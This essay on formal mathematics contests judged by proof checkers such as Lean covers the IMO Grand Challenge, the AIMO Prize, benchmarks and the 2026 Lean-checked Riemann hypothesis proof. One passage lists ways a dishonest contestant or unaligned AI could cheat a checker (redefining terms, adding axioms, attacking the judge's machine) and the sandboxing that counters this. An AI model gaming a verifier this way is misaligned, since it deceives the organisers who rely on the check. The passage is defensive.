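# Formal mathematics prizes as models for safety challenges with mechanically checkable answers

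## How a proof checker judges an answer

A formal mathematics prize is a contest in which a computer program, rather than a jury, decides whether a proof is correct. The organisers state a problem in a formal language, a notation exact enough for a machine to process. Contestants submit a proof in the same language, and the program accepts or rejects it. Many contestants are AI systems, and the format suits them because the program can check any number of submissions at any hour and fluent prose doesn't affect the result. This also makes the format an appealing model for prizes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, where experts often disagree about what would count as success.

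Such a contest relies on a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical statements and proofs that people or AI systems write in a formal language. Most of the relevant contests use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released as open-source code in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle and Mizar are also proof assistants. Lean's users maintain *mathlib*, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), gives its size as 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions by 772 contributors. With mathlib, contest problems can use terms such as "prime" or "continuous" without defining them from scratch.

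In a formally scored contest, someone writes the claim to be proved in the proof assistant's language. This is called the *formal statement*. A contestant then supplies a proof, and the *kernel*, the small part of the proof assistant that makes the final check on finished proofs, accepts or rejects it. lean-eval's public *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* works this way. Its organisers post hard statements without proofs, outside participants submit solutions, and the leaderboard ranks participants by how many statements they have proved.

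### A small problem in Lean

Take the claim that for every natural number n, the number n² + n is even. An organiser could post it like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem always_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n ^ 2 + n = 2 * k := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads mathlib. After the name `always_even`, `(n : ℕ)` means "let n be any natural number", and the part after the next colon means "there is a natural number k such that n² + n = 2k", or in other words, n² + n is even. Everything before the word `sorry` is the formal statement. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the contestant must replace with a real one.

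A beginner on a Lean users' forum, rzeta0 (2024), in *trouble starting a simple proof (n^2+n is even)*, chose this claim as an exercise and got stuck. Several people helped, and the shortest proof came from a user named Damiano Testa. This is a close variant of it:

```lean
theorem always_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n ^ 2 + n = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, rfl | rfl⟩ := n.even_or_odd'
  · exact ⟨m * (2 * m + 1), by ring⟩
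  · exact ⟨(2 * m + 1) * (m + 1), by ring⟩
```

The `obtain` line uses a mathlib theorem that every natural number is either 2m or 2m + 1 for some m to split the problem into two cases. Each line below it gives a suitable k for one case. If n = 2m, then n² + n = 4m² + 2m, which is twice m(2m + 1). If n = 2m + 1, then n² + n = (2m + 1)(2m + 2), which is twice (2m + 1)(m + 1). The `ring` command checks the algebra.

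Commands such as `ring` are *tactics*, programs that construct a long, fully explicit object called a proof term. The kernel checks this object rather than the lines above. Lean treats every statement as a type (roughly, a category of object) and every proof as an object of that type. Here the proof term is a function that takes any n and returns a number k together with evidence that n² + n = 2k. The kernel works out the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the formal statement. It does not try n = 1, n = 2 and so on, because the one function covers every case. If the contestant had offered m(2m + 2) in the even case, `ring` would have failed, since twice that is 4m² + 4m, and the kernel would have had no complete proof to accept.

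Now suppose the organiser slips and writes "there is an n such that" in place of "for every n":

```lean
theorem sometimes_even : ∃ n : ℕ, ∃ k : ℕ, n ^ 2 + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨3, 6, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof consists of the number 3, the number 6 and the sum 9 + 3 = 12 (`norm_num` is a tactic for arithmetic). The kernel accepts it, as it accepted the real proof, because it correctly proves what the line now claims. The slip ruins a good problem when the expression is n² + n, but with n² + 1 it could also mislead the organiser. "For every n, n² + 1 is even" is false, as n = 2 shows, but "there is an n such that n² + 1 is even" is true, as n = 1 shows. An organiser who mistook a machine-checked proof of the second statement for a proof of the first would believe something false.

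The meaning of a formal statement can also depend on definitions that the statement doesn't show. Mathlib already contains a version of the example, which LeanSearch lists in *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Nat.Even* as `Even (n * (n + 1))` with a one-line proof. To understand it, a reader has to look up `Even`, which LeanSearch defines as follows: a is even if a = r + r for some r of the same kind as a. For natural numbers this is the schoolbook meaning, but it makes every fraction "even", since 1 = ½ + ½ and any other fraction can be halved the same way. If the organiser mistakenly let n range over fractions, `Even (n * (n + 1))` would look the same but would be true for a reason unrelated to the problem.

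### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking is routine because it requires no new ideas. The contestant had to think of splitting the problem into even and odd numbers and find the right k in each case. The kernel only has to confirm that each step follows by a fixed rule, and a longer proof means more of the same checking.

In research mathematics, finding a proof can take far more computation than checking it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The successful group involved on the order of 10,000 AI agents at once, reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, and used roughly 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares proof checkers, includes a test file named "navier-stokes-euler",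 which Lean's official kernel checks in 11.2 minutes of computed processor time. The same kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check all of mathlib, and the fastest rival checker takes about one minute.

These figures can leave out the work of translating a proof into a form the checker accepts. OpenAI's system needed another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. A formal contest requires contestants to do that translation, and a human mathematician may find it the most laborious part.

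The claim can also be much shorter than its proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 filled 175,187 files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of those files contain everything the proof claims to establish. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checker accepted the whole export in 27 minutes 42 seconds. A person can therefore read the two short files to learn what the result is and let software check the rest.

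A rejection is much less informative than a pass. It means only that this proof does not work. The statement may be false, or true with a proof that nobody has found yet.

### Who needs to be trusted

Freer and Subramanian compare the set-up to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another, who has no reason to trust the first, checks it. If the proof term has the right type, the theorem holds, whether the proof came from a Fields medallist, a language model or a program that shuffles symbols at random.

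The tactics don't need to be trusted either. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, gives the example of Aesop, a library that helps users generate proofs. Aesop contains a definition that Lean's kernel would reject, but users can still rely on its proofs because the definition only helps to find them and never becomes part of them. Rocq Prover's *Core language* makes the same distinction between the tactics that build a proof and the kernel that verifies it.

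Correctness therefore depends on the kernel, which is why its developers keep it small. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through, whereas a bug in a tactic only wastes time. Freer and Subramanian put the official kernel at about 8,000 lines of code, short enough for a determined person to read and for outsiders to reimplement. Many have done so, and the Lean Kernel Arena tests dozens of checkers, including one written in COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs they should reject and 150 valid ones they should accept. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the reason to use several checkers at once is that a bug in one will hopefully not be in another. The precaution is warranted, since people found bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026.

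For a contest with money at stake, a kernel alone is not enough. A dishonest contestant could cheat without touching the kernel by redefining `Even` so that the problem becomes easy, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom (an assumption that Lean takes without proof), or submitting code that attacks the judge's computer while Lean processes the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for both "high-reward proof competitions" and "unaligned AI". The organiser writes a challenge file, like the one with `sorry` above, and the contestant returns a solution file. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine from hostile code. It checks that the theorem in the solution, including every definition it depends on, is identical to the one in the challenge, that the proof uses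 only permitted axioms (normally Lean's three standard ones), and that every chosen kernel accepts the proof.

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a pass to mean that the statement is proved. According to the Lean Language Reference, even with comparator, Lean's logic must be free of contradictions, comparator and its sandbox must work correctly, the checkers must not all share the same bug, and the hardware must not malfunction. The trusted base doesn't include the contestant, but it does include whoever writes the challenge file, because the file must not contain a human error or present the theorem in a misleading way.

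If the challenge file states the wrong theorem, the checker can correctly pass a proof of something other than what the organiser wanted. This differs from a sandbox leak, which can make the pass itself false. Freer and Subramanian call the problem "specification risk", and adding more kernels does not reduce it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things about Alpöge's proof. The first was that the statement was correct, based on careful vetting by experts in Lean and in number theory. The other three were for software to check: that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the checkers accept it.

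### Three ways to score mathematics

The simplest way to score a mathematics contest is to ask for a number and compare it with an answer key. This takes almost no effort and leaves little to dispute, but it doesn't show the scorer how the contestant reached the answer. In this format, the running example would become something like "what remainder does n² + n leave when divided by 2?" A contestant who works out 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30 will notice the pattern, answer 0 and get full marks without proving anything. Flipping a coin to choose between 0 and 1 will also earn full marks half the time. Contest designers can make guessing much harder by choosing problems with large, unpredictable answers, but they still cannot ask for a proof in this format.

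Human graders can give partial credit. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians, participants face six problems over two days and can earn up to seven points on each, according to Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*. Graders can therefore reward a good idea with a flawed execution. They can also notice that a contestant has proved an easier claim than the one set, or that the problem contains a misprint. But people struggle to check large volumes of work. The Simons Foundation describes a "trust bottleneck" in research mathematics. Nobody can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and journals they trust. A tired grader can also miss a gap in a long proof, and two graders can disagree about whether there is one.

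Machine checking catches a gap on page forty as reliably as one on page one, and the founders of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for an AI system that can win an IMO gold medal, adopted Lean for it. However, the verdict is only pass or fail, so a proof with a brilliant idea and one missing step scores the same as a blank page. A pass also doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Any human grader would have objected at once to `sometimes_even` as an answer to the original problem, but the kernel cannot compare it with that problem. Machine scoring therefore still depends on the judgement of the people who write the formal statement, and if they get it wrong, nothing later in the process is likely to catch the mistake.

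In mathematics this is often manageable, because the problem is stated in clear language before anyone formalises it, and a competent reader can compare the two versions. It is harder in software. Freer and Subramanian include a toy program that reads a list of decisions, each either "allow" or "deny", and returns a single verdict on whether to grant access. They state what they call a key safety property, that one "deny" anywhere in the list always produces the verdict "deny", and prove it in a few lines of Lean.

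The program returns "deny" for every possible list, even one that contains only "allow". It returns "deny" if the list is empty or starts with "deny". If the list starts with "allow", the program drops that entry and checks the rest until it reaches a "deny" or runs out of entries, and either way it returns "deny". The theorem is true and the kernel is right to accept it, but the program never grants anyone access.

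In a lecture example this does no harm, and anyone who tried the program once would notice. A modern AI system is much harder to inspect, and it is far from clear that anyone can write down, in a formal language, everything it must and must not do. A pass certifies only the statement as written, so a proof that an AI system is safe would certify only that it meets the formal definition of safety used in the statement.

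## What the mathematics contests score and who decides

The best-known plan for a Lean-judged contest never led to a competition. Most contests that took place relied on answer keys or human markers. The developers who attempted Olympiad problems with Lean-based systems translated the problems into Lean themselves.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

The IMO Grand Challenge began on a forum for Lean's users, where Leonardo de Moura's post *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019) consisted of two links to the proposal for an AI that could win Olympiad gold. The contest had no prize money. When a forum member asked about a reward, de Moura joked about glory and seven-digit salaries. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the challenge's committee, wrote in the same thread that he had laughed when the idea came up at a conference that April, because computers seemed "a million miles" from solving such problems.

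Under the IMO Grand Challenge's proposed rules, the AI receives each problem as a Lean statement and must return a Lean proof. The organisers called this format *formal-to-formal*, or F2F. Lean's kernel must check each proof within 10 minutes, which the organisers thought was about as long as a human judge spends on a human's solution. The AI gets the same 4.5 hours for each set of three problems as a human contestant, but it can use unlimited hardware. Its makers must release it as open-source code before the first day of the Olympiad, in a form others can easily reproduce. It can't query the internet, and it gets no partial credit.

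The lack of partial credit makes a gold medal harder to win. Each problem is worth seven points, so a contestant graded all-or-nothing can only score a multiple of seven. The cutoff for gold was 29 in both 2024 and 2026. A person could reach it with four complete solutions and one point for a decent start on a fifth problem, while an AI under the F2F rules would have needed five complete solutions.

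The organisers changed their stated reason for using Lean. Their original reason, which Commelin (2019) quoted in *F2F* on the day of the announcement, was "To eliminate the need for human judges". The organisers later said they wanted to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules, which is a more modest and realistic aim. Even with a perfect kernel, the contest would have needed people to write the Lean statements and review some of the answers.

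The organisers called the rules preliminary and never finished them. A year after the launch, Lacker (2020), in *Current status?*, asked whether any teams were working on a solver. Buzzard replied that the immediate interest was in collecting Olympiad problems in Lean, of which very few existed. Another member asked how to write a problem that asks for an unknown value, and was told the forum had discussed this at some length without finding a satisfactory answer. In August 2023 Buzzard confirmed that the committee had done nothing in years. Jason Rute, a regular on the forum, thought the challenge had always been "more of an idea than a concrete plan". He also doubted that anyone would enter without expecting to score above zero. Another member pointed out that mathematicians could hardly complain about AI teams' claims when the committee had set no standard for them to meet.

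Daniel Selsam, who created the challenge, had meanwhile changed his mind about which kind of system would win. In January 2023 he wrote in Lacker's thread that formal systems were now the underdog, because they needed a lot of hard work that people had little incentive to do, while systems that wrote ordinary prose would improve anyway as language models grew. He was largely right. Prose-writing models reached gold-medal scores in the summer of 2025, although a Lean-based system solved the same five problems.

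### One set of statements for every entrant

Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected problems for the 2024 Olympiad, did much of the work that the Grand Challenge's own committee had left undone. In Lacker's thread he set out four conditions for an honest contest:

- The problems are new, and entrants finish building and training their systems before anyone sees them.
- The marking criteria are public and objective enough for outsiders to verify the marks. The Olympiad's own mark schemes are not public.
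- Entrants declare in advance that they are taking part, so that they can't announce good results and bury bad ones.
- Independent people agree before the contest that each formal statement accurately translates the original problem.

Myers didn't think any public claim of AI success at the time met the conditions on new problems, advance declarations or independent statements. Machine checking by itself doesn't meet any of these conditions. It helps with the marking criteria, but only after someone has decided what the Lean statement should be.

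Stating a problem in Lean requires choices that ordinary mathematical writing doesn't. To express "positive integer", for example, the writer has to pick one of at least three types of number. In Lean's natural numbers 3 − 5 equals 0, because that type contains no negative numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0 rather than an error. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a set of public guidelines, Myers tried to settle these choices before any contest. He recommends a general number type with a separate assumption that the number is positive, since mathlib contains more theorems about the general types. The writer also has to handle division by zero deliberately, although ordinary mathematics takes for granted that nobody does it. The Lean version must also cover the whole problem. If the original asks for a proof that two conditions are equivalent, the Lean version must require both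 directions.

His sample file presents Fermat's Last Theorem as though it were problem 6 of an Olympiad held in 1637. It asks for every n such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The contestant has to fill in both the answer, {1, 2}, and the proof. The kernel checks the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the answer doesn't merely restate the question.

Even when two Lean versions of a problem are both correct, one can be much easier for a particular AI than the other. Yutaka Nagashima, who builds proof tools for Isabelle, offered to enter the Grand Challenge in 2023 and wanted to translate the problems himself for this reason. He wrote in Lacker's thread that the complexity of the search can shift dramatically with the framing. His request is reasonable for an entrant, but it makes systems harder to compare because each one works on slightly different versions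 of the problems.

In *Suggested formalization conventions*, Myers (2025) argued for a single, independently written set of formal problem statements. Human contestants normally get one version of the problems in any given language, and he saw no reason to treat machines differently. If the conventions are published well in advance, entrants can also write practice problems in the same style. He did not object to developers also testing their systems on their own translations, since the difference between the two scores would be informative.

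With a shared set, the organisers also have to choose a version of Lean and mathlib. An AI that has learned theorem names from an old version of mathlib may struggle with a new one, so its developers will want the organisers to choose an old version early. But if the organisers want entrants to share their improvements to Lean and mathlib as they go, they have to use a recent version. Myers suggested that they could announce a recent version shortly before the start and treat the ability to cope with it as part of the test.

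Stating a problem formally also requires definitions of its terms. By April 2025 Myers's collection had only five of the six problems for each year from 2020 to 2024, because mathlib lacked some of the geometry. Much of his work was adding concepts such as the incentre of a triangle, and he warned that a benchmark would otherwise favour topics the library already covered.

Myers had Lean versions of the 2025 Olympiad's problems ready that July. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) wrote that if several AI teams reported formal-to-formal results without using a common version, they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". Rute doubted that Numina, the only team that had publicly said it would take part, would use Myers's versions. He also remarked that there "aren't exactly rules here", although the Grand Challenge had proposed rules six years earlier.

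### A contest that also accepts counterexamples

SAIR, a foundation that promotes AI in science, runs a contest that avoids most of the trouble with translation. In each equational-theories problem, entrants get two equations about an unspecified operation and must determine whether the first implies the second. A Lean judge accepts either a proof of the implication or a finite counterexample.

Suppose the question is whether x ∗ y = y ∗ x implies (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z), meaning that if the order of two inputs never matters, the brackets never matter either. A counterexample needs only the numbers 0 and 1. Let 1 ∗ 1 = 0 and let every other combination give 1. Swapping the inputs never changes the result, so the first equation holds. But (0 ∗ 0) ∗ 1 = 1 ∗ 1 = 0, whereas 0 ∗ (0 ∗ 1) = 0 ∗ 1 = 1, so the second equation fails. Lean can confirm this by checking the table of values.

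In a contest that accepts only proofs, a contestant who realises that a statement is false has nothing to submit. Here, the contestant can submit a counterexample, which is as conclusive as a proof. The problem already consists of two equations, so there is also very little to mistranslate. However, some implications hold for every finite table and fail only for an infinite one. The format does not suit these, because they have neither a proof nor a finite counterexample.

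### The AIMO Prize

The contests with the most money have not used a proof checker to score answers. XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in November 2023 with a fund of $10 million. According to the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, $5 million of this is a grand prize for the first AI model to reach gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition. The model must take problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that people can read, which an expert panel marks by normal Olympiad criteria. Winners must follow AIMO's rules on public sharing. David Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, contrasted the prize with the Grand Challenge. AIMO's format is informal-to-informal, meaning that both problems and solutions are in ordinary mathematical language.

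AIMO also offers smaller progress prizes, which don't require worked solutions. Entrants submit their systems to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Each system returns a whole number for each of 50 problems, and the contest's software compares these numbers with an answer key.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) reproduces one of the second edition's reference problems as a template with adjustable numbers. With one set of numbers, triangle ABC has sides BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39. Point X lies on side AC, and the line BX bisects angle ABC. Y is another point on the circle through A, B and X, at the same distance from C as X. The line XY meets BC at E. The contestant must find the length BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and submit m + n.

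The length is 702/49, so the correct submission is 751. Adding the numerator and denominator has no geometrical meaning and serves only to turn the answer into a single whole number that software can match. A system gets one mark for 751 whether it proves each step or estimates the length numerically and looks for a nearby fraction.

The format also rewards systems that attempt a problem many times and submit the most common number. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a comparison of AIMO systems, the 2024 winner took a vote among 48 attempts at each problem and the 2025 winner used 64. The votes are easy to count because correct attempts produce the same number, however they reach it. This tactic wouldn't work for proofs, since two correct proofs can look completely different and somebody still has to judge whether each is correct.

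The first progress prize ran from April to June 2024 and used problems below Olympiad difficulty. The AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* gives the total as $1.048 million. The top five teams shared $253,952. The rest, roughly $794,000, was for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public leaderboard, which contestants could see during the contest, and the private leaderboard, which decided the prizes. If no team did, the money would roll over to the next year. Team Numina won with 29 out of 50 and received $131,072, according to *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). To win any money, a team had to publish its code, method, data and model.

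A team from NVIDIA won the second edition in 2025. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* gives the team's score as 34 out of 50, within a five-hour limit on four of the company's L4 processors. The team made no progress on the public problems in the last days of the contest and took first place only when the private problems decided the ranking. The Grand Challenge would have let the team use any amount of hardware, so the two formats would have measured rather different things even with the same judge.

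By the third edition, the bonus had roughly doubled from its original size. A forum member, Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, listed prizes of $270,000 for first place and $1,589,248 for reaching 47 out of 50. Buzzard, who advises AIMO and sits on the Grand Challenge's committee, replied that the contest had nothing to do with Lean. More than 4,000 teams took part, and in March 2026 the top leaderboard score was 46, one short of the bonus threshold. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an entry that scored 42 with an off-the-shelf model and only eight attempts per problem. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) put the year's prizes at over $2.5 million in its announcement of a July event, *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026).

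Rising scores on an answer key don't show how the systems get their answers. Štefánik and colleagues made this question the subject of a separate contest. The organisers take a problem that a model has solved and vary it, for example by changing a triangle's side lengths. They label the solution "robust" unless the model fails most of the variations. Contestants must predict the label from the model's behaviour and internal workings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One simple method, which reads the label from the model's internal activity, was right about 58% of the time, and another, based on the model's confidence, reached 69%. The organisers also found that their variations could systematically mislead frontier models of the time, including GPT 5.2. This evidence about reasoning is indirect, and it takes a lot of work to gather because the original scoring covered only the answers.

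AIMO went back to judging proofs in June 2026, when it announced a contest with six Olympiad-style problems and expert graders, open only to systems built on three families of fully open language models (AIMO Prize, 2026). This format resembles the grand prize much more closely than the earlier contests did. NII's announcement of its July event mentions winners of the main progress contest and of two side prizes, but no grand-prize winner. To win the grand prize, a model must achieve a gold-level score and enter an AIMO-approved competition, and its makers must share it publicly.

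### AI systems at the Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

AI systems have also attempted the Olympiad's own problems, some with Lean proofs and some with written solutions. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a geometry program, together scored 28 out of 42, one point below the cutoff for gold. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) notes that they also took longer than the human contestants were allowed. AlphaProof was a closed system, so their attempt would have failed the Grand Challenge's requirement on openness as well as those on score and time.

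People at DeepMind translated the problems into Lean by hand, but the system found any unknown answers itself. According to Myers, DeepMind did not finish a Lean version of problem 5 on the day it received the problems. He also objected that DeepMind's Lean statements put new definitions in the assumptions of a single theorem, which he considered unnatural in Lean.

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced Lean-checked solutions to five of the six problems in 2025. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the developers also translated each problem statement by hand, that this was the only human formalisation in the process, and that the system wrote the many intermediate claims in its proofs without help. The Lean checks are very strong evidence that the proofs are correct, but the contest result is weaker because the developers wrote the version of the exam that their system sat.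 Nothing suggests that they made the problems easier, but readers can't use the score to compare Aristotle with a system that worked from different statements.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered the same Olympiad with models that wrote ordinary prose, so no one had to write Lean statements of the problems for them. People marked the results. Both models solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) called this the first time that AI systems had crossed the gold threshold. Google worked in official collaboration with the Olympiad.

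The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to read the solutions. MathArena is a site that tests AI systems on recent competitions. Mislav Balunović, who runs it, explained in Myers's thread that leading models had almost exhausted the contests with numerical answers by April 2025, so his team had moved on to proofs from the USA's national olympiad. He said the bottleneck was drawing up a grading scheme and reading everything the models wrote.

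An obvious remedy is to let language models do the marking, as NVIDIA's 2026 entry did to choose which proofs to submit. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which works entirely in natural language. It starts with 384 attempts at a problem. Two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model then each judge every attempt eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. If none passes, it revises the most promising attempts using the criticisms and tries again, for up to eight rounds. Finally, three versions of the model mark the surviving candidates 48 times each, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

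Official Olympiad graders gave the six submissions 30 points, one more than the cutoff for gold. Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 got full marks, and problems 3 and 6 got one point each. Under the Grand Challenge's rule against partial credit, the same performance would have scored 28 and missed gold.

The system's own AI markers had estimated its score at about 32 points, and after the contest a separate jury of AI models arrived at about the same figure. Both estimates were about two points too high because the AI markers gave credit on problems 3 and 6 that the official graders did not. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model-based markers share a blind spot. The error was small overall, and the AI markers tracked the official result well on the other four problems, but they were wrong on exactly the two problems the system couldn't solve. The second panel did not reveal this mistake, which a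 proof checker wouldn't have made.

Human marking is uncertain too. The team left the system running after the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours of searching it found a better solution to problem 6. A panel of independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 points out of 7, but they had no access to the official mark scheme, so nobody knows whether the Olympiad would have given the same mark. In 2023, Myers had already raised this objection to prose entries.

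The table sets these formats side by side.

| Contest or entry | Problem and answer | Judge | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge (2019) | Lean statement; Lean proof | Lean's kernel, all or nothing | None | Rules stayed preliminary; committee inactive |
| AIMO progress prizes (2024–2026) | Ordinary text; whole number | Answer key | $1.048 million in the first edition; $1,589,248 for 47/50 in the third | Winners scored 29/50 and 34/50; top leaderboard score of 46/50 in March 2026 |
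| AIMO grand prize | Ordinary text; readable solution | Expert panel | $5 million | For the first gold-level model that meets AIMO's conditions |
| Lean entries at the Olympiad | Developers' own Lean statements; Lean proofs | Lean's kernel (a geometry program for AlphaGeometry 2) | None | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28/42 in 2024; Aristotle: five of six problems in 2025 |
| Prose entries at the Olympiad | Ordinary text; written proof | Human graders | None | OpenAI and Google DeepMind: 35/42 each in 2025; NVIDIA: 30/42 in 2026 |

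### Benchmarks

An Olympiad offers six new problems a year, which Rute considered too few and too hard to measure steady progress. Researchers fill the gap with benchmarks, fixed collections of problems that anyone can use at any time. Three of them recur in work on Lean:

- **miniF2F** has 488 statements, from fairly easy competition problems to Olympiad ones, in Lean and several other proof assistants. OpenAI's repository divides the Lean statements between a file for development and a file for testing, and includes proofs of some of them.
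- **ProofNet** has 371 undergraduate problems, mostly from textbooks, and also tests whether an AI can translate mathematics into a formal language.
- **PutnamBench** has more than 600 problems from the Putnam competition for university students in the United States and Canada.

The best systems had solved nearly all of miniF2F by the end of 2025, so it is no longer much use for comparing them. High scores on older problems may also reflect solutions a model has already seen. In Lacker's thread, Rute said that some researchers don't think this matters much, while others think it invalidates all the results so far. He placed himself in between and recommended testing on theorems newer than a model's training data. Lean's kernel can't detect memorisation, because a memorised proof is still correct.

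Many benchmark statements also include the answer that a human contestant had to find. PutnamBench keeps separate leaderboards for systems that receive the answer and systems that don't. In July 2025 a newcomer to the Lean forum pointed out in Myers's thread that the leaderboard with answers listed many systems and the one without answers was empty. CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, did have results for systems that weren't given the answers. Researchers later rewrote miniF2F to remove the advantage of having the answer.

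Google DeepMind has its own public collection of Olympiad problems in Lean, some adapted from miniF2F and mathlib's archive. *The formal-imo benchmark* describes an unexpected difficulty. The developers often took the English text from copies of the official papers, and the copies frequently contradict one another. Myers had a similar problem with Olympiads before 2006, for which most of the papers on the official website are retyped and some paraphrase the original. He asked people to send him scans of the sheets contestants received.

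## The case for making the checker the judge

The main argument for letting a proof checker judge a contest is that everyone can settle the rules before anyone has a result to defend. Daniel Selsam made this argument for the IMO Grand Challenge in September 2019, in Commelin's forum thread. Commelin had asked whether human judges could say why they should trust a Lean solution, or why it deserved a gold medal. Selsam answered that the rules were still open to debate and that he had two conflicting goals. He wanted people to agree on the scoring in advance, and he feared that human judges might make it hard to "preempt post-test controversy". He also wanted to keep to the spirit of the Olympiad, which to him meant accepting only high-level proofs.

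Human judges can publish a mark scheme in advance, but they still have to decide how it applies to a solution that nobody foresaw, and by then a contestant's medal or prize money depends on their decision. A contestant using Lean can run the same checker as the organiser on their own computer. Once the organiser has published the formal statement, the version of Lean and the permitted axioms, anyone who checks the same file will get the same verdict.

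The drawback Selsam saw was that a sophisticated *decision procedure*, a program that settles every question of a certain kind by a fixed calculation, might win gold with "incomprehensible low-level proofs". He would probably have considered that a quirk of the test rather than progress in AI. His partial remedy was the 10-minute limit on checking. If an AI used Sturm sequences, a technique for counting the real roots of a polynomial, its submission would have to include proofs of all the relevant facts about them, and Lean would have to check everything within the limit. If low-level proofs still got through, the organisers could shorten the limit. A time limit is a crude filter, since checking time depends on the amount of computation in a proof and is a poor guide to whether a person can follow it.

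Mario Carneiro, another forum member, suggested that the organisers allow all of mathlib but keep the right to reject a solution that used "some cheating theorem". That would have brought back the judge's discretion. By 18 September Selsam had concluded that any formal proof Lean could check in a reasonable time should count. He had wanted both a fixed rule and readable proofs, and when the two conflicted he kept the rule and gave up on guaranteeing readability. Jason Rute had offered a way to accept this by thinking of the contest as a computer Olympiad, like computer chess, where a win counts even if the moves are ugly, rather than as the human Olympiad with a computer as judge.

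### The Riemann hypothesis

Selsam's contest never took place, but in November 2026 Lean's users had to judge a far more important proof, and they did it in about a day. The proof concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that this function equals zero only at points on one particular line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

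On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the announcement was a four-page note with no accompanying paper. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read 50 pages a day would need more than 13 years to read that many.

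The statement, on the other hand, takes two lines in mathlib. Here it is spread over more lines, with a translation of each part after the dashes:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta equals 0 at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
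    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the well-understood exceptions. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a Lean function must return a value for every input, even though the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. A number theorist who knows a little Lean can compare the Lean statement with the textbook version in a few minutes.

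The two lines do depend on definitions elsewhere in mathlib, above all that of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added this theory and the formal statement to the library. The article came out 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so whoever wrote the statement could not have tailored it to his proof. The same project produced a Lean proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a result known since the nineteenth century. This is some evidence that the definitions are right, because wrong ones would be unlikely to support the standard proof.

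The criteria for judging the proof were also public beforehand. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The four points that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified came from those questions.

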